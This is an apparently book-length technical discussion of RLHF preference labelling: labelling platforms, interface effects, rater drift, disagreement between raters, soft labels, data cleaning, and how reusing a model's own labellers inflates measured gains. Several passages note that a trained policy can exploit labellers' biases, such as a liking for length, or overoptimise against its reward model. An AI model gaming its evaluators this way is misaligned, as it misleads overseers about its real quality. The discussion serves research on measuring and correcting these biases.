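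A fair test would randomly assign labellers to the old and new set-ups and give both groups the same comparisons. A simpler test would change one thing at a time, such as by having half the labellers write first impressions. Stiennon and colleagues ran neither test. Practice and feedback seem the most likely causes of the improvement, because they directly taught labellers the researchers' standard. The website made practice and feedback easier to provide, but a team could offer both through a vendor's software if the vendor allowed it.

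### What a team gains by owning the platform

A team with its own platform knows who made each label and how long it took. It can track a labeller's work over months, see whether a mistake is common to everyone or limited to one person, and choose which labellers judge the same comparisons. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 labellers, and any two of them rarely judged the same samples. If a team of 40 had five people judge each of 500 comparisons, any two labellers would share about six comparisons on average.

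A team with an in-house platform can also change the labelling interface at any time. Stiennon and colleagues built a website with separate layouts for first impressions, comparisons and scores, and space for labellers to explain a choice or object to a question. It stored all the answers in one database.

The main drawback of an in-house platform is the engineering work, and the freedom to design tasks also makes new mistakes possible. To save reading time, Wu and colleagues had labellers work through consecutive passages of a book in one sitting. The labellers had therefore read more of the story than the model had been given when it wrote each summary. For a while, the reward model and the labellers also received different background for the same comparison. Wu and colleagues later listed this arrangement among their mistakes, partly because it had complicated their software.

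The buyer could get many of these benefits through a contract, without building a new website. It could ask for an anonymous code for each labeller, the time spent on each comparison, every label the vendor rejected, and control over which comparisons go to more than one labeller. Without these records, the buyer can't tell whether high agreement reflects good labelling or heavy filtering.

### Vendors and platforms in 2025 and 2026

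Most of the recent public information is about vendors. Wang and colleagues used two for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI managed the labellers for general, scientific and coding tasks, and Translated managed those for other languages. Lambert describes a typical vendor contract, using a small one of about $500,000 as an example. The buyer and vendor agree on instructions, and labels then arrive weekly for about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data. The aim is for the labels to be visibly improving the model by week four or five.

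Weekly batches allow some correction between deliveries, but vendors schedule skilled labellers weeks in advance, so a buyer whose model is late can't simply postpone the work. It may have to collect comparisons on answers from a model it no longer trusts. Since labels are most useful on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, a delay can waste much of the money spent on labelling. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. This is one practitioner's account, with no figures on how often it happens.

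Companies with popular chatbots can also collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows users two answers so they can choose the better one. The company controls the interface and doesn't pay users for their choices, but it can't train them to follow a guideline. According to Lambert, these choices may be used to train later models or only to evaluate current ones, depending on the application.

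### How the screen affects the choice

Lambert notes that the effect of small interface changes on preference data is not well studied. The best large experiment is on a related task, labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five screen layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. The definitions were the same throughout, but the share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across layouts.

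Kern and colleagues had people label tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using different screen layouts. People applied each label least often when both questions were on one screen, where ignoring a box saved a click. In two other layouts, they answered one question for all their tweets before going through them again for the other. Moving a question from first to second lowered hate-speech labels from 33.5% to 31.8% and offensive-language labels from 59.0% to 54.4%. The researchers suggest that tired labellers may have done worse work in the second half. A preference task that asks for five scores after each choice could have similar problems.

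Asking raters to score answers instead of choosing between them can change which model wins. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and choices for the same pairs of answers and found that the two gave different results in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure overstates the effect of the format, because ties counted as a separate result, so someone who scored both answers 6 and then chose one was counted as inconsistent. People also disagreed considerably when the format was the same.

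Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on choices and another on scores. They used each to select the best of several answers from the same language model, and asked people to judge the results. The table shows each system's lead over the original language model, in percentage points of win rate.

| How people judged | System trained on choices | System trained on scores |
|---|---|---|
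| Choosing between answers | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| Scoring each answer | 4 | 5 |

Each system did better when people judged it in the format used for its training labels, although the difference was only one point when they gave scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the training labels and people made the final judgements, so the result can't be due to the same labellers doing both. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a developer that replaces its evaluators but keeps the same question may still overrate its own method.

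The wording of the question can matter too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short clips of a car that lost a point for each move and gained points for coins and for reaching a goal. One clip might have the higher score so far, while the other showed better driving toward the goal. Training people to apply one of these standards brought their choices close to it, and changing only the question had a significant effect in some settings. In a follow-up, training on one standard failed to carry over to a new game, possibly because the task was too tiring. The game is very different from chatbot answers, but raters asked "Which answer is better?" must also choose whether to judge what an answer has achieved so far or where it is leading.

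A better interface can also help people judge more accurately. *DxHF* (2025) tested one that splits each answer into separate claims, highlights the important ones and links related claims across the two answers. In an experiment with 160 crowdworkers, accuracy rose from 61.6% with an ordinary interface to 66.3%, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer. If mistakes were independent, a majority of three people using the ordinary interface would reach about 67%, so the extra 18 seconds improved accuracy nearly as much as two more labellers would. But the experiment used only ten conversations. A language model also picked out the claims, and if it misses an important one, every labeller may miss it too.

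Answer order is the easiest effect to control. Suppose two models are equally good, but one choice in ten is a careless click on the left-hand answer. A model that always appears on the left will win 55% of the time. If the sides are random, both models will win 50% of the time, and the careless clicks become random error. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people's choices fell on the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The human figure doesn't prove that people ignore order, because if researchers shuffle the answers after people have chosen, half the choices will land on the second answer regardless of any order bias.

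Randomising which side of the screen each answer appears on doesn't correct for a preference for longer answers. Differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the larger Reddit summarisation model trained on human feedback and the same-sized model trained without it. However, Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the answers people chose and the ones they rejected. The preference seems to depend on the task and the instructions, so each project has to check for it.

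The influence of formatting is harder to check from labellers' explanations. Only 5.9% of the reasons labellers gave for their HelpSteer2 preferences mentioned style, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that their advice to focus on substance had worked. But labellers who know they should ignore style are unlikely to give it as a reason, even if a neat list influenced them. A more direct test would have two groups of labellers compare the same answer with the same competitor, showing the answer to one group as a bulleted list and to the other as a paragraph.

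Raters also use scales for preference strength differently, so one person's "much better" is another's "slightly better". Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point scale and found, for each labeller, the confidence level above which the researchers agreed with that person 80% of the time. They used only labels above this threshold when choosing between reward models. Setting a threshold for each labeller requires a platform that records who made each label.

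Labels from AI raters also depend on task design. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that changes in task design altered language models' labels 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. To detect this, teams need to label some of the same items under a second design, because labels can be perfectly repeatable under one design and still change under another.

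### Drift in raters' standards

Raters' standards can drift during a project even if the guideline stays the same. People get used to better answers, learn from feedback or get tired, and new labellers replace old ones. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as labellers adjusted to the changing policy's output. This was one of the problems with scores, and the project later asked labellers to choose between answers instead. Choices are less vulnerable to drift because labellers see both answers together, but they can still change their minds about what makes one better.

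To watch for drift, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a fixed model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. If labellers had begun to prefer one source more often, that would probably have meant their standards had changed, but the preference rate stayed roughly constant.

The check is cheap but not very sensitive. With 200 such comparisons in a batch, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the check would miss a small change. It can also miss a large change that affects both sources equally. If labellers began to reward longer summaries, for example, the rate would change only if one source tended to write longer ones. Repeating some identical comparisons months apart, with the same labellers where possible, would show more directly whether individual labellers or the team had changed.

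Drift can also distort evaluations of a finished model. If evaluators judge an old model in March and a new one in September, some of the apparent improvement may come from a change in the evaluators. To avoid this, the same people can judge both models in the same week, in random order.

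## Deciding what a disagreement means and how to use it

When four labellers split two to two over a pair of answers, the team can ask a fifth person, discard the comparison, or train on all four labels. The right choice depends on why the labellers disagreed, which the vote count doesn't show.

### Five causes of a split vote

| Cause | Example | Sign in the data | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
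| A slip | A labeller misses a wrong date in one answer | Other labellers outvote the slip | The right answer wins more reliably |
| An unclear task | A user asks the model to pretend to be a database server; one answer describes the server, the other acts as one | Labellers' reasons fit different readings of the request | The split remains until somebody settles the reading |
| Taste | One answer has 356 words, the other 53 | The same people favour short answers elsewhere | The team knows the size of the split more precisely |
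| Values | One answer refuses a request that the other fulfils | The same people take the same side on similar requests | The team knows the size of the split more precisely |
| No settled preference | Two polite replies to "Hello" | The same person's choice changes from day to day | The vote drifts toward 50–50 |

Slips and unsettled preferences are easy to confuse, because either can lead a labeller to choose differently when they see the same comparison again. A majority vote will usually recover the choice that a labeller who slipped would have made on a careful reading, but there is no such choice to recover when the labeller has no settled preference.

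*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the contested pairs that HelpSteer2's makers had left out of the original release. The paper called a comparison "diverging" if labellers disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them saw only a slight difference or none. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons met this definition, as did 24% in HelpSteer2.

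They built a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset. Three of the researchers then tested the list on 50 more from each. Each column adds up to more than 100% because a comparison can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
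| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from labellers' mistakes. The table shows only that most disagreements have a plausible explanation, and nobody knows how often that explanation is the true one. It has no row for labellers' slips, since "errors" means faults in the answers, which some labellers may have missed or forgiven. The researchers also assigned the causes themselves, afterwards. If two answers differed in length, they could attribute the disagreement to length even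 if one labeller had clicked the wrong button. Some disagreements must come from slips, because a majority of three labellers matched OpenAI's researchers more often than a single labeller did.

A single disagreement is also poor evidence that a comparison is contested. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, both by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two. Two students judged each pair, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. In each format, the two students were far apart on roughly one item in ten, but these items mostly differed between the formats, with an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical lists.

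Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that difficulty depends more on the format than on the answers. Ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the result too, because no group did the same format twice. When the researchers worked out each student's preference from the scores, it matched that student's direct choice 60% of the time. Two different students choosing between the same answers matched 59% of the time. (Both figures count "no preference" as a third option. Kappa puts the students slightly closer to themselves than to each other, at 0.50 against 0.40.)

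### Raters who disagree with themselves

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked about the same issue at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that some preference labels also come from people who have no opinion. They think others are judgements that people form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

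They looked for both in PRISM's scores from 1 to 100 and in the ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In *PluriHarms*, 100 people each rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

Ghafouri and colleagues first used software to find pairs of similar texts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its ratings were at least 15 points apart. On this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

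Many of these gaps may be reasonable, because PRISM asked participants to give different scores to different answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and only 44 of those 65 came from the same model.

In PluriHarms the requests were similar but never identical, and all 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests. The researchers judged that in four of these pairs, one request was more harmful than the other. In one pair, for example, one request asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils. By the paper's figures, about 106 ratings put the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The paper's total of 240 inconsistencies only adds up if it includes these ratings.

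The 44 exact repeats in PRISM are better evidence. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, each time after the same "Hello". The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real preference. They attributed 14 to preferences made up on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

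These classifications are the researchers' interpretations. The researchers examined only inconsistent cases, so the percentages don't show how common empty answers are overall. PRISM participants also scored several answers side by side, so a plain greeting might deserve a lower score next to a warmer one.

PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, yet 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points within a pair. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The 91 people who rated both requests also scored the first higher on average, at 80 compared with 65. Individual slips would largely cancel out in an average, so either the wording swayed people in the same direction or the requests weren't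 quite equivalent.

### Testing the 18.6% and 13-point results

The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label on 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by more than 13 points. This result doesn't use score gaps at all. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme with at least five requests:

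inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings of, say, privacy requests are as scattered as ratings picked at random. The researchers then split the raters at the median.

The average ratings of the two halves differ by 13.19 points. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that, about 6.6 points.

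For the harm labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the majority vote on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% appears to come from adding the two, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%. If so, the published figure overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters, which changed about one label in nine.

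Interpreting even the one-in-nine figure requires a comparison that the paper doesn't give. Removing half of the 100 raters at random would typically move the vote on an evenly divided request by about five percentage points, enough to flip some close votes. Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline requests.

The biggest problem is the ratio itself, because raters who distinguish mild requests from serious ones are counted as less consistent. Suppose Ana and Ben rate five requests about self-injury that range from cautious to dangerous. Ana rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, while Ben rates them all 90. If their other ratings are equally varied, Ana has a high ratio and Ben has a ratio of zero, so he counts as more consistent. He is also stricter, with an average of 90 against her 60. The example reproduces the paper's finding that inconsistent raters are more lenient,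 although neither Ana nor Ben gave contradictory ratings.

This could easily have happened in PluriHarms. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each original request at 11 levels of harm. People's ratings rose with the intended level (correlation 0.59), so a careful rater's scores ought to vary within a theme.

These are also ratings, while most reward models learn from choices. Someone whose scores drift by 30 points may still put the same answer first every time. But choices can change too. In the small test, people repeated only 68% of their own choices after three days.

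Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measures would improve a reward model. Their cheapest recommendation, to show each rater 5–8% of items a second time with at least 20 others in between, is sound either way. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to the $5,000 cost of a 10,000-label job. Repeats won't reveal that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "comforting", since both will be consistent.

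### Random error weakens a preference, but shared bias can reverse it

Let P be the share of labellers who would prefer answer A on a careful reading, and let e be the chance that a labeller slips and marks the other answer. Votes for A come from people who prefer A and don't slip, P(1 − e), and from people who prefer B and do slip, (1 − P)e. Adding these gives:

observed share for A = e + (1 − 2e)P

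The effect is clearer when measured from an even split:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½)

Slips therefore multiply A's lead by 1 − 2e. This factor is positive when e is below one half, so the preferred answer still wins. The table shows the effect when 90% of labellers prefer A. The last column gives the difference in reward that best fits the votes under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Slip rate e | Observed share for A | Reward gap |
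|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |

Carelessness alone won't raise the error rate e above one half, because even someone clicking at random is right half the time. A higher rate would require sabotage or labellers who read the scale backwards.

The team can't estimate e, the probability that a rater slips, from the vote alone. A 74% share for A could mean that 90% of people prefer A and raters slip a fifth of the time, or that 74% prefer A and nobody slips. Showing raters the same items twice can separate the two cases. If raters slip independently with probability e, they will match their own earlier choice (1 − e)² + e² of the time, so a repeat rate of 68% implies e = 0.2, provided every reversal is a slip. The team can then calculate the share of people who prefer A as P = (observed share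 − e) / (1 − 2e).

Adding labellers doesn't correct a bias that many of them share. Suppose 70% of labellers would prefer the shorter of two answers if they read both, but 40% are in a hurry and pick the longer one without reading. The shorter answer gets 0.6 × 70% = 42% of the votes and loses. More labellers from the same pool will only bring the result closer to 42%. With the same preferences, the longer answer wins once more than about 29% of labellers take the shortcut.

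Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under mild conditions, a standard reward model will rank answers by their average value to people if the noise in people's judgements is independent and has the same distribution for every answer.

Real noise is unlikely to be so even. Labellers can quickly see whether an answer is tidy, but checking its accuracy takes work, so they will probably make more mistakes about accuracy. Their votes then understate the preference for accuracy more than the preference for tidiness. Neither preference is reversed, but a policy trained on the rewards may still give up some accuracy for tidier formatting.

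### Majority votes and soft labels

The simplest way to combine several votes is to keep the majority's choice. A 7–3 vote and a 10–0 vote then give the same label, so the training loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, however close the vote was.

A soft label keeps the share of votes instead. If p is the share that chose A, the loss is:

loss = −p log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

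For a 7–3 vote, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by 0.85, as with the first-date summaries. If the gap grows to 2, the loss rises from 0.61 to 0.73, and training narrows it again. Training on the ten individual labels has the same effect, so a team that has kept every vote needs no special software.

Soft labels should therefore teach a reward model to be less decisive where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on majority labels and on all the individual labels:

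| Measure | Majority labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MultiPref | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| Detecting contested comparisons, MultiPref | 0.458 | 0.438 |
| Detecting contested comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 0.482 | 0.489 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much with 500 test comparisons per dataset. The detection score is the chance that a model shows a smaller reward gap on a contested comparison than on an agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Neither method beat guessing. Using all the labels made the models less confident in general, but no better at identifying contested comparisons. On MultiPref comparisons with high agreement, for example, their average confidence in the answer they favoured fell from 79% to 67%.

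Part of the reason may be that a reward model gives each answer only one number. An answer that half of people love and half hate can end up with the same score as one that everybody finds mediocre. A soft label of 50% doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

Soft labels record how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for poorer students. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers the chatbot's usefulness by one point for each of the well-off 80% and raises it by ten points for each of the other 20%. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of users vote against mentioning the grants.

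The researchers show that standard training ranks answers by how often each one beats the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of an answer from comparisons alone, however many there are. A developer who cares about the students who need the grant has to ask raters how much an answer matters, or decide the question without relying on a vote.

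### Dropping contested comparisons

Dropping comparisons on which labellers disagree will automatically raise agreement, as HelpSteer2's filtering did, so the filtering should be judged by whether it improves a model trained on the remaining data.

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally hurt their reward model. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) ran a much larger test, applying 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets and training a language model on each result with DPO. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers.

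One method Yeh and Li tried improved the score on all four datasets. They removed a comparison if more than half of six public reward models ranked the rejected answer higher. They also tried keeping these comparisons and reversing their labels.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant data | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
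| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing the suspect labels helped only on Anthropic's data, where labellers and researchers had agreed unusually rarely. It did harm on the other three datasets, so many of the suspect labels were probably close calls or reasonable choices rather than mistakes.

Across the 13 methods and four datasets, 30 of the 52 results were worse than with no cleaning, even though some methods had an advantage because Yeh and Li tried several amounts of cleaning and reported the best.

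These results don't overturn the OpenAI finding. Stiennon and colleagues filtered trained labellers' work by confidence and agreement, whereas Yeh and Li mostly used AI models to filter data of mixed origin. Their most successful method used reward models to select which labels to remove, and another reward model scored the outcome, so some of the gain may come from scoring tendencies that reward models share. In a separate comparison of the answers, GPT-4o rated the cleaned version at least as good in 65–77% of cases, but that figure includes ties.

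Filtering out contested comparisons looks most useful when a dataset contains many plain mistakes, and a team should test it on its own data before relying on it. If labellers disagree mainly about refusals, filtering will remove much of the data about when to refuse. The reward model will still score refusals, but it will have to extrapolate from other kinds of answers.

### Weighting raters

A team can give more weight to reliable raters instead of dropping anyone. If each comparison has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently, the best weight for a rater with error rate e is log((1 − e)/e). A rater who is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is wrong 30% of the time gets 0.85, so two of the less reliable raters can't outvote one of the more reliable ones.

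The difficulty is estimating e. Measuring it by agreement with the majority penalises dissenters, as screening tests do. Measuring how consistently people repeat their own choices, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, avoids this penalty, but it may give more weight to someone with a fixed habit, such as picking the longer answer, than to someone who reads both answers and hesitates. Repeat consistency is therefore better used to remove people who answer at random than to decide how much to trust the rest.

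### Modelling the spread, the groups or the individuals

A reward model can learn a range of scores for each answer instead of one. In one version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. σ is large for a divisive answer and small for a mediocre one that everybody feels the same about.

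The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on all the labels preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The researchers then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, so that answers with a serious downside did badly. The best version preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

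The improvement came entirely from the cautious scoring, since the same model judged by its average scores preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time. The disagreement also came from two sets of instructions, which is a sharper division than most differences of taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared scores for ready-made answers and did not train a chatbot on those scores.

Zhang and colleagues built a similar model that also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. It was as accurate as their ordinary reward models and better at detecting contested comparisons, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than guessing but too low to rely on for any single comparison.

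A developer could also predict the preferences of particular groups, but traits such as age and politics are a weak guide to how an individual will judge a particular answer. In PluriHarms, people who had encountered more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. Such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27%.

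Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to each person improved the models' predictions across the methods they tried, though plenty of error remained. They had 150 ratings from each person. A company could collect that many from its labellers, but not easily from each new user.

Even predicting everyone's preferences doesn't settle what a model should say when it can't tell who is asking. Suppose one answer is worth 9 to 80% of users and 2 to the other 20%, while a second answer is worth 7 and 6 to the same groups. The first has the higher average (7.6 against 6.8), but the second is better for the group that does worse (6 against 2). Someone has to decide whether to maximize the average or the worse-off group's score, because preference data doesn't determine which is right.

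### One standard or many

A single standard is easiest to justify when the researchers' own judgement defines quality, as it did in OpenAI's summarisation project. Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. A labeller on such a project stands in for the researcher, so if the two disagree, the label is wrong, whatever the labeller's reasons. The team therefore has a fixed standard and can check whether its labels are getting closer to it.

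Some behaviour also needs a single rule, because a model can't half refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues note that developers who care about differing views often set a consistent policy for contested cases, such as refusing if any user thinks the model should, or asking for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous. A majority vote could easily contradict either policy.

Xu and colleagues argue for preserving disagreement between raters. They accept that some of it is error, caused by carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty screen, and that teams should reduce it. They call the rest human label variation. People weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently because they have different values, and a single label turns those differences into an artificial consensus. Earlier researchers argued for keeping this variation because it could improve model performance. Xu and colleagues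 want developers to preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), even at extra cost.

They also answer the objection that a model must do one thing or the other with a comparison to courts. When judges disagree, a court issues one binding ruling but records the dissents, and later courts can draw on them.

Forcing people to choose a winner can exaggerate how much they disagree. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians accepted or rejected each of three answers to questions about life in Malaysia, with three people judging each question. For 85 of 107 questions (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers. One example is the country's year of independence, where a sensible answer can be either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia came into being.

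The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted answers, and isn't evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. They accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure does show why a lost comparison shouldn't count as a rejection, because most people may have been happy with the losing answer too.

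The two sides disagree less about summaries than about politics or religion. A company can reasonably decide how long its summaries should be, but it has a much weaker claim to decide which of two sincere moral views is a labelling error. Ghafouri and colleagues' objection that some labels express no view applies to both sides. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that telling variation from error is still difficult in practice.

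A team that hasn't decided how to treat disagreement can at least keep every vote, with an anonymous code for each labeller. It can then calculate a majority at any time, but if it stores only the majority, the individual votes are lost. HelpSteer2 at first included only combined labels, and Zhang and colleagues could study its disagreements only because its makers still had the individual labels.

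## How a model's own labellers can overstate its gains

When the labellers whose preferences were used to train a policy also judge whether it is better than the last one, their votes can make its improvement look bigger than it is. The policy has learned what these people like, including things the developer never meant to reward. Using them is still convenient, because they know the guidelines, have passed the screening test, and already have a contract with the developer.

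### From a labeller's bias to an inflated win rate

Suppose a labeller's score for an answer has two parts:

score = q + b

Here q is the answer's quality by the intended standard. The bias, b, is whatever the labeller adds or subtracts for other reasons, such as length or a confident tone. Labellers also make random errors, which pull win rates toward 50%, but the calculation below leaves these out.

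The reward model learns from labellers' choices, which depend on the sum q + b. If a labeller picks the longer of two answers, the label doesn't show whether they chose it for its length or its content. Even a perfect reward model with unlimited labels would therefore learn q + b.

Next, the policy learns to raise that sum. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best possible policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model:

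π_new(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

The new policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The factor is the same whether the reward comes from quality or from bias. Suppose quality q and bias b vary independently among the starting model's answers and each follows a bell curve. The average of each then rises by its variance divided by β. If the standard deviation of bias is only 22% larger than that of quality, bias supplies 60% of the gain.

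Finally, the same labellers compare the new policy with the old one. In an invented example, the new answers are better by 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the labellers' bias adds another 0.6 in their favour. With a total gap of 1.0, the labellers prefer the new policy in 73% of comparisons. Evaluators without the bias would prefer it in 60%. So 13 of the 23 points by which the labellers put the new policy above an even split come from bias.

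Collecting more votes from these labellers doesn't remove their bias. They can even favour a policy that has got worse. If its quality falls by 0.2 in log-odds and their bias adds 0.6, they will still prefer it 60% of the time.

Evaluating a model on new prompts doesn't remove the bias that comes from using its own labellers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes its human evaluation as unbiased because the prompts had played no part in training. New prompts do test whether the model has learned something general, but a model that has learned that its labellers like long answers can use this to win their approval on prompts it has never seen.

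Labellers don't share the reward model's own mistakes, so they will mark down a policy that exploits them, as they did when Stiennon and colleagues optimised a policy too hard against their reward model. But labellers will struggle to notice a policy that exploits their own bias.

### Where the bias comes from

Replacing the labellers removes only some of the bias, because it has three sources:

b = personal bias + pool bias + set-up bias

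Personal bias is one labeller's quirks, such as a dislike of exclamation marks. Pool bias is what people recruited in the same way have in common, perhaps because they are mostly young graduates who passed the same test. Set-up bias comes from the guidelines, the interface and the working conditions, and would affect almost anyone who did the job. Suppose the 0.6 in the example consists of 0.1 from personal bias, 0.2 from the pool and 0.3 from the set-up:

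| Who compares the two models | Remaining bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own labellers | 0.6 | 73% |
| New people from the same pool, same set-up | 0.5 | 71% |
| People from an unrelated pool, same set-up | 0.3 | 67% |
| People from an unrelated pool, corrected set-up | 0 | 60% |

The original win rate was 13 points too high, but hiring new labellers from the same agency lowers it by only two points, which a developer could easily take as proof that the figure was sound. How the error divides between its sources therefore matters when interpreting tests with held-out evaluators, such as OpenAI's test of InstructGPT.

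The part of the gain that comes from labellers' personal quirks should shrink quickly as a team grows. Suppose a policy trained on one person's choices would gain 0.8 from that person's quirks. If 40 labellers share the work equally and have unrelated quirks, their average quirk is 1/√40 as strong. The policy moves 1/√40 as far toward it, and the team values each step 1/√40 as much, so the gain is 0.8/40, or 0.02. If one of the 40 supplies 24% of the labels and does the same share of the evaluation, the gain is about 0.06, roughly the same as for 14 labellers who share the work equally.

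Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied datasets in which crowdworkers wrote questions and sentences to test language understanding, rather than preference data. In OpenBookQA, one of the 84 writers produced 24% of the examples. The researchers held back all the work of five writers at a time and trained a model on the rest. The model's accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on those writers' questions than on a random selection of the same size. In MNLI, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples, the same test gave results ranging from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 2.5.

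Harder questions could explain some of the falls in accuracy, so Geva and colleagues also moved some questions by the most prolific writers into the training data. In two of the three datasets, accuracy on those writers' other questions rose by 10 to 20 points. The model had lacked examples of the writers' habits, and the researchers recommended having different people write the training and test data. A written sentence reflects far more of its author's habits than a click on the better answer does, so learning individual habits probably raises accuracy less in preference data.

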